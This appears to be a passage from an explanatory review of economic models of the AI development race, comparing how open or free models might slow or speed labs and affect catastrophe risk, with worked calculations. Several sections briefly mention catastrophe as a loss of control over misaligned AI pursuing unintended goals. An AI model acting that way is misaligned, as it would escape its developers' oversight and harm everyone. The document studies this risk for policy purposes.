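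The model assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross it. Disagreement about either would presumably make it harder for them to settle on a joint pace. But the model also assumes that the firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the damage to everyone else.

### How far racing labs overshoot: Gan's hurdle

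Gan estimates the difference between the pace labs choose separately and the pace they would choose together. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power, which doubles every six months, to capability research.

Delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means people spend more months living with dangerous systems. In the cases Gan calculates, the benefit from added knowledge is usually larger. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period.

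In a race among N identical labs, each lab decides whether to arrive a month earlier by weighing one drawback against two benefits, assuming its rivals don't change their timing. This comparison determines where it stops speeding up.

1. The danger rises. The lab's own research accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so the cost it faces is V/N.
2. The payoff comes a month sooner, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate.
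3. The lab's chance of winning the prize rises by κ·(1/N)·(1 − 1/N), where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds. Relative to everything the lab expects to own, this is worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's combined value.

The lab stops speeding up when V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that a month of delay must clear before a racing lab accepts it:

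V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In Gan's main case there are three labs, r is 0.25 percent a month and κ is 0.075. The prize is worth three times as much as the business each lab keeps even if it loses, so π is one half. If a lab's own business is worth 1, the lab expects to own 2, which is its business plus a one-in-three chance at a prize of 3. Arriving a month early raises its chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of 2. Discounting adds 0.25 percent, for a total gain of 2.75 percent. Since the lab bears only a third of the added hazard, it will wait only if V is at least three times that, or 8.25 percent.

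That hurdle, 8.3 percent after rounding, is the sum of 0.25 points from discounting, (N − 1)r, or 0.5 points, from the hazard externality, and 7.5 points from the contest for the prize. A common rule that delayed every lab at once would leave each lab's odds of winning unchanged and would include the whole hazard, so a month of delay would be worthwhile whenever V was above 0.25 percent, one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

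### What the calibration gives

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

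The hurdle rises from 5.0 percent with two labs to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Each new lab lowers the share of the danger that any one lab takes into account and adds a rival from which that lab could take the prize. The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three labs, so labs may then slow down as others join.

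The extreme rows are partly due to what Gan leaves out. Labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, so nothing stops them from putting all their computing power into research, except the fixed 5 percent for safety. At the other end, the common rule is almost a complete halt in capability research. With a delay of at most a year, even a rule that binds everyone leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

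These figures illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan fitted κ to an assumed racing speed, with half of all computing power going to research, so the calibration can't show that the contest is strong. It does show that discounting and the hazard externality, which together come to 0.75 percent a month, are far too weak to explain racing at that speed despite that much danger.

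A different explanation is that labs think the danger is smaller. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's, and the common rule would bring the risk down to 3.8 percent. Below about 12 percent, discounting and the hazard externality would push labs beyond the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, though the risk given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. An outsider can't tell from labs' speed alone whether they badly want the prize or doubt the danger.

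The share of the excess risk attributed to the contest also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and the contest explains only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard in effect gives triple weight to every private gain from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share is 65 percent in the main case and 44 percent in the 25 percent case.

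A single lab that slows down reduces the risk only a little. If one of the three labs slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each lab gains as much as before from going faster. If the audits pushed every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs would raise their research share to 75 percent and the risk would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share.

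Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to go slowly wouldn't hold, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it sometimes can. The results differ mostly because labs in Gan's model choose one research share and stick to it, so they can't respond to a rival that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can, and each firm stays slow because it expects the other to respond if it speeds up. Which result fits the industry better depends on how soon labs can see each other's unreleased work.

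### Where a public baseline would enter

None of these models includes a public baseline, although Gan's ideal case, in which labs publish every finding at once, comes close. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing models of AI development largely assume that the winner takes everything, while open and proprietary systems coexist in the market. Adding a baseline requires choosing which parameter it changes, and the choices here are extensions of the models. In the evolutionary race, a baseline would lower the prize B and probably the per-round benefit b. Neither appears in the short-race thresholds, so a smaller prize would change little until B/W fell close to b. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a baseline would most naturally lower α, the profit growth that a firm gets from its own progress. This would reduce both cutoffs, so firms would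 pace at hazards where they now race. If free systems instead made a rival's progress less harmful, β would fall, the lower cutoff would rise and pacing would be harder to sustain. In Gan's model, a baseline would reduce π, the prize's share of the value at stake. Gan calculates that cutting π from 0.5 to 0.25, with κ unchanged, lowers the risk with three labs racing from 75 to 49 percent.

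## The view that a public baseline weakens the race

The simplest argument for this view is that a company has less reason to rush toward a product if customers can get something nearly as good for free. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor turned this argument into a small model in 2024. She had seen people claim that open models intensify the race, and she guessed that they don't and may even ease it. Her model is one of the few that explicitly include a public baseline.

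### Less profit above the baseline

In Taylor's model, a customer gets f(x) dollars a day of value from a model that cost x to train, and f rises with x. The best open model cost x. One company sells a closed model that cost more, y. Customers can have f(x) free, so the company can charge each of them at most

f(y) − f(x)

per day. With n identical customers and m days, its revenue is n·m·(f(y) − f(x)). That falls whenever the open model improves, so a company that hasn't yet built a closed model has less reason to start.

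A company that already sells one faces a different choice. It compares its present model with a better one that would cost z. Per customer per day, the upgrade adds

(f(z) − f(x)) − (f(y) − f(x)) = f(z) − f(y)

As long as the open model is worse than what the company already sells, its value cancels out of the gain from the upgrade, so improving it doesn't change that gain. Once the open model overtakes the company's current one, the current one earns nothing, and the upgrade adds only f(z) − f(x). This gain is smaller than before and shrinks further each time the open model improves.

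Suppose the company's current model is worth 14 dollars a day to a customer and the upgraded one would be worth 18.

| Value of the free model | Company earns now | Company earns after upgrading | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 13 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 16 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The third column also shows what a newcomer would earn with the better model if nobody else sold a closed one. Suppose the upgrade costs the established company 3 dollars per customer per day, and building the better model from nothing costs a newcomer 6. A baseline at 13 then keeps newcomers out but doesn't stop the established company from upgrading, and a baseline at 16 stops both. So a rising baseline probably reduces the number of racers before it slows those already racing.

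Taylor also considers an open model that improves partway through the period. The upgrade then earns its full gain only until the open model overtakes the old closed one. Her model can be extended to a baseline that starts at 10 dollars a day and rises by a dollar every month. The old model earns 4 dollars a day in the first month, then 3, 2 and 1, and then nothing. The new model earns 8 dollars a day in the first month and a dollar less each month, so it earns money for eight months. The upgrade adds about 780 dollars per customer over that time. If the baseline rises by two dollars a month instead, the upgrade adds about 420. The argument therefore depends heavily on the measured delay between closed and open models.

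Taylor's model has only one closed company. She expects competition between closed companies to weaken the incentive further, because companies with equally good models would undercut each other until the price was close to zero, unless each model was better at different tasks. She also lists effects she left out, including that open models may make closed ones easier to train, which could strengthen the incentive.

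Some opponents of open weights make much the same prediction and object to the result. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in *Arguments against open source AI are very bad*, a blog post defending open models, predicts that AI could become a "public good" if open-weight models come to dominate. According to *Open-source communism*, another blog post, Ball considers open weights "decelerationist" because free models as capable as those of the big labs would destroy the labs' business, make it harder for them to raise capital, and so constrain their research. This is the post's own summary of his argument, which it disputes. It points out that Google, Microsoft and Meta all have their own programming languages and had no trouble paying for the work. It also argues that as models become more alike, customers will choose a company for its tools and integrations.

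If that is right, the labs will survive, but the effect on the race is less clear. Suppose the company's tools are worth an extra 3 dollars a day and the free model is worth 16. If the tools work only with the company's own models, it earns 1 dollar with the old model and 5 with the new one, so the upgrade is again worth 4. If the company can put the free model into its own product, it earns 3 dollars without upgrading and 5 with the upgrade, which is then worth only 2. A company could usually do this with an open-weight model but usually not with a rival's free chatbot. In this extension of Taylor's model, open weights therefore weaken the race more than a free chatbot of the same quality does.

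### When research helps the competition

A free product takes customers away from a company. A baseline for building also gives its rivals some of the benefit of its research. d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out what that does to the amount of research firms do. Two firms first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. If a firm does an amount x of research, its own cost per unit falls by x and its rival's falls by βx. The number β, between 0 and 1, is the spillover. When the firms choose separately, each does

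x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

Here a − A is the highest price anyone would pay minus the starting cost per unit, b is how fast the price falls as the firms sell more, and γ is how expensive research is.

Each firm does less research as the spillover rises, because research that lowers its rival's costs makes the rival a tougher competitor. With a − A = 10 and bγ = 2, each firm does 2.86 units of research with no spillover, 2.22 when half of its research spills over, and 1.43 when all of it does.

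That seems to support the view, but research that leaks also benefits more firms. A firm's cost falls by its own research plus β, the spillover, times its rival's research. In the example, the total reduction is 2.86 with no spillover, 3.33 with a spillover of one half, and 2.86 again with full spillover. Firms with full spillover therefore do half as much research as firms with none, and their costs fall by the same amount. If AI labs behaved this way, sharing could save them a good deal of money without slowing the technology.

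In the same model, firms that choose their research jointly do more of it than separate firms whenever the spillover β is above 0.5. At full spillover in the example, they do 4 units each instead of 1.43. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin count this as a benefit because research in their model is harmless and firms do less of it than is best for society. Labs that coordinated in an AI race would slow down only if they also took the danger into account.

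In a correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that generic research tends to spill over more than specific, applied development. By that reasoning, published work on general training methods would weaken the incentive to do more such work, while companies would keep competing over the details of their own products.

### A smaller gap between winning and losing

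Governments care less about profit, so the argument for them depends on how much they lose when a rival wins the race. Roussel and colleagues call this the winner's advantage, W. In their model of two states competing for superintelligence, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for both states. A safe loss is therefore worth nothing when W = 1 and as much as a safe win when W = 0. Roussel and colleagues include in W the hostility between the states, how quickly winning becomes a military advantage, and the spill-overs that reach the loser. A public baseline would act mainly on the spill-overs, but this is an interpretation because the model doesn't include one.

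A state that races gains speed and runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. If both pause, one of them still wins eventually, but safely. A joint pause, or moratorium, is stable if neither state would gain by racing alone. The laggard is harder to satisfy, and its condition is

C ≥ W/(1 − s) · (1 − e^(−B)) · P − 1

where s is the safety level of a state that races (0.85), B is the advantage it gets from racing, and P is the leader's chance of winning when both states follow the same policy. The leader's own condition has its chance of losing, 1 − P, in place of P. B equals 1 − s divided by σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. The more uncertain the technology, the less a state gains by racing.

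Roussel and colleagues illustrate a setting with two equally capable states and σ = 0.1. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1) and the loser gets nothing, each state averages 0.5 from a joint pause. A state racing alone would win 82 percent of the time and average 0.57, so it races. If the loser gets half the winner's payoff (W = 0.5), a joint pause is worth 0.75 and racing alone 0.66, so the state pauses.

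The table gives the lowest C at which each state would pause.

| Winner's advantage W | If the rival also pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 3.93 |

The thresholds for C + 1 are proportional to the winner's advantage, W, so halving W halves them. Lowering W helps much more with keeping a moratorium than with starting one when a rival is already racing. Even at W = 0.5, a state would pause alone only if it thought a catastrophe would be about four times as bad as winning would be good.

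Under the formula, a baseline for building could also help by bringing the laggard closer to the leader. If the leader is ahead by 0.1 on the capability scale, the laggard joins a moratorium only when C is at least 2.79, while the leader joins when C is at least 0.39. If the two are level, each joins when C is at least 1.59. A joint pause requires both to join, so it becomes possible at a lower C when they are level. In the 2013 model, a smaller lead made the leader less careful, so the two models differ on whether a smaller gap is good.

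Fortune's commentary *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) makes a similar case for the United States and China without a formal model. Each would continue its national security programs, but both could treat civilian AI as a global public good, which could weaken the arms race narrative. However, W is probably highest for the military systems that this proposal excludes. Free models reduce W only if the loser soon has much of what the winner has. Free access to an older chatbot would do little to reassure a state that fears a rival will subordinate it with an unpublished superintelligence.

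### Sharing the winnings

Developers could also make losing the race less harmful by promising to share the prize. In *The Windfall Clause* (2019), O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any profits so large that no firm could earn them without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough. The donations would benefit humanity broadly. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way of distributing profits, since taxes may be insufficient if a few major labs monopolize a windfall.

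Bova and colleagues added the clause to the 2013 race model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms may not like the good causes as much as they would like the money, so there is also a "donation enmity" d. At d = 0 a firm is just as happy to see the money donated, and at d = 1 it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause has the same effect on safety as reducing enmity from e to

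e · (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

In the earlier example where the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has a lead of 0.1 and enmity is 1, so it sets its safety at 0.1. With d = 0.4, pledging half the prize raises its safety to 0.16, and pledging about 94 percent raises it to 1. The leader then keeps very little of the money, but its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.625 because it no longer faces a 90 percent chance of losing everything.

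Bova and colleagues find that firms would often want to sign. If two firms sign before they know their capabilities, with enmity 0.5 and μ = 2, pledging even the entire prize makes both better off as long as d is at most about 0.4. This limit on d is higher in more dangerous races, where firms have less to lose by signing.

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and by the time the winner has to honor it, the winner may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. A public baseline doesn't depend on a promise, because people already have the free system. But a baseline contains only what developers have already released, while a clause can apply to the final prize, which is what the race is about. Leading firms would also be less willing to agree to a baseline, since it reduces their ordinary income now, but a laggard can create one without their agreement.

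### A race that nobody can lead

Gan takes the argument furthest with an ideal baseline for building, where every lab publishes its capability findings at once and works from the same frontier. In Proposition 3, Gan states that labs in this situation choose the same pace as under a common rule.

The proof is short. Let z be the average share of computing power that the N labs put into capability research. The common frontier depends only on z, so all labs arrive on the same date, T(z), and face the same cumulative hazard, H(z). Each has an equal chance of winning the prize Π, and each also has a business worth B if no catastrophe occurs. With a monthly discount rate r, every lab's payoff is

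e^(−H(z)) · e^(−rT(z)) · (B + Π/N)

The last factor doesn't depend on what any lab does. Speed therefore can't improve a lab's odds, and the contest is gone.

Now let one lab raise its research share by a small amount ε. The average rises by only ε/N. The hazard goes up by H′(z)·ε/N, where H′ is the rate at which hazard increases with research. Arrival comes forward by τ(z)·ε/N months, where τ now stands for the months saved per unit of research, and each month saved is worth r. The lab stops adding research when the two sides are equal:

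H′(z)·ε/N = r·τ(z)·ε/N

The N cancels, leaving H′(z)/τ(z) = r. The left side is V, the value of a month, so the condition is V = r, the same as under the common rule.

The hazard externality also disappears. Every lab's payoff contains the whole shared hazard H(z), so a lab that speeds up bears all the danger its research adds, rather than one Nth of it, as in the ordinary race. Compared with the same increase by all the labs, one lab's extra research adds one Nth as much danger and brings arrival forward by one Nth as much, so each lab makes the same tradeoff between danger and speed as a common rule.

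In Gan's three-lab calibration, full publication therefore gives the same figures as the common rule, with 0.06 percent of computing power going to research and a 6 percent risk of catastrophe. If only the contest is removed and the labs keep separate frontiers, 0.33 percent goes to research and the risk is 12 percent.

The result determines only the average amount of research, not how much each lab does. Gan also assumes that research affects a lab only through the arrival date and the danger. If labs had to give up paying customers to do research, each would rather leave it to the others, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, and the pace would presumably fall further. The common pace is also the best one only for the labs, because it doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

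### Whether the prize is what shrinks

No lab publishes everything at once, so a smaller prize is the more realistic case. Cutting the prize's share of the value at stake from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the racing hurdle in Gan's calibration from 8.3 to 4.5 percent a month. Labs then put 8.4 percent of their computing power into research instead of 50 percent, so the risk falls from 75 to about 49 percent. Halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning has the same result, because the result depends only on the product of that effect and the prize's share.

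The prize has to shrink by more than half for its share to halve. The share falls to 0.25 when the prize shrinks by two thirds, from three times the business a losing lab keeps to an amount equal to that business.

A public baseline might also shrink the business rather than the prize. Free models compete most directly with ordinary services that many companies can provide, and those services are all a losing lab would have left. If the prize stayed the same and each lab's fallback business shrank by two thirds, the prize's share would rise to 0.75. Gan calculates that case too, though not as the effect of a baseline, and finds that labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research and the risk rises to 81 percent. If the prize and the business shrank in the same proportion, nothing would change, because the labs would have less to gain by racing and less to lose in a catastrophe.

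Gan's and Taylor's models differ most in whether progress depends on revenue. In Taylor's model, the company has to cover the cost of training, so lower revenue can make an upgrade unprofitable. In Gan's, the labs' computing power grows whatever they earn, so the outcome depends on how their stakes are divided between winning and merely surviving. Lower profits are therefore a better reason to expect a slowdown if labs need revenue and investors to fund their next training run than if they already have the money and are competing for later rewards.

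### Late and partial publication

Gan's ideal case fails if releases are delayed at all, because the publishing lab then has a head start as long as the delay. As a rough estimate from the calibration, a lab facing two level rivals would win 40 percent of the time with a four-month head start and 46 percent with seven months, compared with 33 percent when all three are level. Delays of this length match the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for open-weight models on cyber tasks. Publication would then limit the lead a lab could build, but the lab would still gain something by being first. Labs can also keep some research private indefinitely, which gives them the same reason to hurry as before. Fudenberg and Koh find that delay has a similar effect when firms try to keep a slow pace.

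It also matters who publishes. In the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, a team gains by opening its model if outside contributors advance it more than the release advances its best-placed rival. Suppose three teams stand at 100, 90 and 60, and any team that publishes gains 5. If the leader's release moves the second team from 90 to 100, the leader's margin shrinks from 10 to 5, so the leader keeps its model closed. If the third team's release moves the leader only from 100 to 101, the third team cuts its deficit from 40 to 36, so it publishes. These numbers are illustrative, but Mladenovic and colleagues draw the same conclusion about teams that are far behind. Gan's result depends above all on the leader sharing its findings, and the leader has the least reason to do so.

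A government could change this by making openness more rewarding. Mladenovic and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act already gives open-source developers some exemptions, which lower the cost of compliance, but that these don't depend on a team's position in the race. In the example, the leader would publish only if such benefits gave it more than 5 extra units of progress, while a laggard would publish without them.

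### Rivals abroad

Gan's proposition covers the labs of one country, but foreign labs can also read what those labs publish. If the foreign labs published everything too, the same argument would apply to all the labs together. If they read without publishing, they could combine the shared frontier with their own private work and get ahead, while the domestic labs could not. The domestic labs would then have a strong reason to stop publishing. Gan notes that sharing findings only among domestic labs would require restricting foreign access, but a baseline that excludes foreigners is no longer public.

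A foreign government may also respond differently from a company. A free model makes it easier for a company to build a better one but harder to sell it. A government that had given up on catching up might decide to enter the race because building a better model had become easier, and lower profits would not deter it if it wanted military or economic power.

### Misuse of public systems

None of these models includes the harm that outsiders could do with a public system. In Gan's model, the catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, which Gan interprets as misalignment, meaning that an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Roussel and colleagues also model a loss of control, and Taylor's model has no risks. A baseline can therefore look safe in these models partly because they leave out misuse by terrorists and criminals.

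In Gan's main case, full publication cuts the risk from 75 to about 6 percent. By a rough calculation, publishing would still be safer unless the missing risk, catastrophic misuse, exceeded about 73 percent over the period. In the milder case, where racing carries a 25 percent risk and the common pace 3.8 percent, the break-even chance of misuse is about 22 percent. Both figures are high, but they assume complete and immediate publication. Real releases would reduce the race risk by much less, while a dangerous model published seven months late would be almost as useful to a criminal as one published on time.

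A free hosted service avoids part of this problem, because the provider keeps control of the model. It is also enough for Taylor's argument, which requires only that customers can use the free model. Gan's argument requires that rivals can build on each other's findings, which a hosted service doesn't let them do.

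## The view that a public baseline makes the race closer and riskier

A public baseline that rivals can build on brings them closer to the leader, leaving the leader less time for safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017).

### Time to pause

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean that developers release their source code as promptly as they can and publish their algorithms and insights freely. That amounts to a public baseline for building AI that stays close behind the frontier. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mostly in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expects more developers to be near the frontier and the last stage of the race to be closer.

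This matters because some safety work may have to wait until the AI exists. Bostrom imagines that designing, installing and testing the safeguards takes six months after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken, possibly by somebody less careful. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated for cyber tasks, a six-month pause could use up most or all of the lead that a top developer's released models have over the public baseline.

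Safeguards can also make an AI less useful. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large enough lead can use the safe one without falling behind. This disadvantage might be temporary, and Bostrom suggests that a frontrunner with a large lead could use the extra time to get other countries to agree on limits.

A larger pool of competitors is also more likely to include someone who will go ahead without safeguards. Suppose each capable developer has a 10 percent chance of being that reckless, independently of the others. With three developers, the chance that at least one is reckless is 27 percent, and with ten it is 65 percent. (The figures are only an illustration, since Bostrom doesn't give any.)

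Bostrom also gives reasons to favor openness. A closer race makes it less likely that a small group monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI. Some people hope it would also improve safety, because many AI systems of similar strength could keep each other in check. Bostrom doubts this, because nothing guarantees that the systems would act in people's interests, and systems built from the same code may all have the same flaw.

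Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to deploy AI too early as their technologies become more alike, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments for free. A shared public model could encourage either behavior, but their analysis doesn't include one.

Bostrom's argument is strongest when developers are limited by algorithms. If computing power is scarce, a lagging developer with few chips stays behind even with free weights. He also assumes that developers release their work much sooner and more fully than companies do today.

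### More racers with less to spend on safety

A public baseline also makes it cheaper to enter the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and catastrophe becomes more likely if one of them reaches AGI.

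A small example, much simpler than their model, gives the idea. Each firm has the same budget and spends a share a of it on speed. Its chance of winning is its speed spending divided by everybody's. If it wins, it succeeds with probability 1 − a, and if a rival wins it gets nothing. When there are two firms, a firm that raises its speed spending by 1 percent raises its chance of winning by about 0.5 percent. When there are five, the same step raises it by about 0.8 percent, because the firm's own spending is a smaller part of the total. With n firms, the equilibrium share is

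a = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

which is 33 percent for two firms, 40 percent for three and 44 percent for five. The risk of disaster is the same percentage. A single firm would spend next to nothing on speed, so in this example the arrival of one rival does more harm than all later entrants together.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for the firms, rather than a positive one, and they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

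Suppose five firms race for a prize worth 10, with a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 20. Even a firm certain to win would have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. But a firm that drops out while the others continue expects to lose 8, while a firm that stays in expects to lose 6.8 because it has a one-in-five chance of winning. So all five race, though each would prefer that nobody did.

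A baseline for building could push an industry past that critical size by making entry cheaper. It could also save every firm money, since none would have to pay for what is already public. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival date forward, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that more resources can improve safety when there are few firms, since each can then do more safety work as well as move faster. Free weights might therefore make an industry safer if it has two labs and more dangerous if it has ten. This inference extends the model, which has no public baseline.

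In Gan's model, by contrast, each new lab brings its own computing power, so the industry's total grows. This is probably closer to what happens when a government or a rich company enters. A model that divides a fixed total better describes start-ups that compete for the same investors, chips and engineers.

One of the three economists had reached a different conclusion a year earlier in Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes the outcome less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. If this model is right, a public baseline would do the most damage when it gives a lone leader its first rival, and who enters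 would matter more than how many enter.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a cautious public entrant, a government-backed project that puts safety before speed. They find that it can improve welfare in some circumstances, partly because private competitors may respond by taking more care. Such a project could create a public baseline by giving its system away, but in the model any extra care by competitors is a response to the project's caution, so a reckless project that gave away an equally good system would not have the same effect.

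### The 2013 model with a public baseline

Bostrom doesn't estimate how much a smaller lead matters. The 2013 model can provide a figure, but it doesn't include a public baseline, so the calculations that follow extend the model to add one.

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader in that model sets its safety at Δ/e, its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A public baseline could change either number. A baseline for building raises every weak team to some minimum capability, which reduces Δ if the second team was below that level. A baseline for use doesn't change capabilities but may reduce e. Bova and colleagues suggest that firms may mind a rival's victory less if being first brings no great advantage, and a good free system would reduce the advantage of being first.

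If two teams have capabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 and enmity is 1, the leader sets its safety at 0.3, so the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If published weights then allow anyone to reach 0.25, the lead falls from 0.3 to 0.15 and the risk rises to 85 percent. If a free chatbot halved enmity and no weights were published, the leader's safety would be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the risk 40 percent. With both changes, safety is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and the risk returns to 70 percent.

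To get the average over all possible races, let f be the baseline as a share of μ, the top of the capability range. Consider any capability level x above the baseline. The lead includes x if one team is above x and the other below, which happens with probability 2·(x/μ)·(1 − x/μ). Levels below the baseline add nothing to the lead, because no team is down there any more. The average lead is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these probabilities over all levels from f·μ to μ:

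average lead = 2·μ·(1/6 − f²/2 + f³/3)

Without a baseline, f is 0 and the formula gives the original average lead of μ/3. At μ = 0.5 and e = 1, the risk is 83 percent, as before. With the same μ and e and a baseline at half the range, f is 0.5 and the bracket becomes 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/12, so the average lead falls to 0.083 and the risk rises to 92 percent. The table gives the risk for other baselines.

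| Baseline for building, as a share of the capability range | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 67% |
| One quarter | 86% | 72% |
| One half | 92% | 83% |
| Three quarters | 97% | 95% |

A free service that rivals can't build on would move the race from the left column to the right one in the top row, so the risk would fall. Published weights would move it down the table, and probably to the right as well, since people can also use a published model. The two kinds of baseline can therefore have opposite effects on the risk. They overlap somewhat, because a hosted system that writes good code may also help a laggard build its own system.

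A low baseline has little effect, because weak teams seldom determine the size of the lead. A baseline at a quarter of the range leaves the risk unchanged if it also cuts enmity from 1 to 0.84, and any larger cut makes the race safer. At half the range, enmity must fall to 0.5 to offset the smaller lead, and at three quarters it must fall to about 0.16. It's hard to believe that a free model would reduce enmity that much between two hostile governments, though it might between two companies.

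New entrants have much the same effect. If the two original teams ignored the published weights, but two newcomers used them and reached exactly the baseline, the figures would not change because the leader would face an equally capable runner-up. Raising the baseline to half the range also increases the risk in a two-team race exactly as much as adding three teams with random capabilities and no baseline. In a five-team race, the same baseline raises the risk only from 92 to 93 percent, because the strongest two teams are usually above it already.

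These results assume that a baseline helps only the teams below it. If a free model added the same amount to every team's capability, the lead and the risk would stay the same. They also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. If luck played a larger part, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a smaller lead would do less harm.

The extension gives its worst result when the baseline reaches the top of the range. All teams are then equal, so the lead is zero and the leader takes no precautions. Labs are also level in the best case of Gan's model, but there none of them can get ahead afterwards, whereas a team in the 2013 model can still get ahead by cutting safety. A single release of weights resembles the 2013 case, since it brings laggards up to some level and leaves everyone free to compete from there.

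### The dangerous laggard

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, and the less capable of two teams never wins when capabilities are public. A desperate laggard therefore adds risk only through the pressure it puts on the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that compete for a strategic advantage from a new technology, such as an AI weapon, and the laggard can act on its desperation.

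Each state's knowledge of the technology is at one of three levels and can rise by chance from one period to the next. In every period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. Deploying a more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that harms both states. A state can reduce the risk by deploying a version one level below the best it could build. The technology is safe at the top level. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which is always less than 1.

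In one illustration, a state runs an 11 percent risk of disaster each time it deploys the best version of the technology it can build, and a 1 percent risk if it stays one level below that. If an attempt with the basic version ends the race 14 percent of the time, a laggard that can build nothing better has an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 3 percent chance of victory per attempt. A state one level higher can build the same version more safely, so it has a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 13 percent chance of victory.

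The laggard gains by gambling if it expects to lose more than 11/14, or 0.79, by letting the race go on. It does so only if it regards its rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster. If the basic version ended the race only 12 percent of the time, the cutoff would be 0.92 and most laggards would wait. Once a laggard catches up, it can use the basic version at a risk of 1 percent per attempt and has no need to take the 11 percent gamble. (The 14 and 12 percent are assumptions added to the illustration.)

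Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a chance. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little hope of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if the laggard catches up. They compare this to a foot race, in which level runners have no need to cheat, runners far behind give up, and a runner slightly behind may be tempted to cut a corner.

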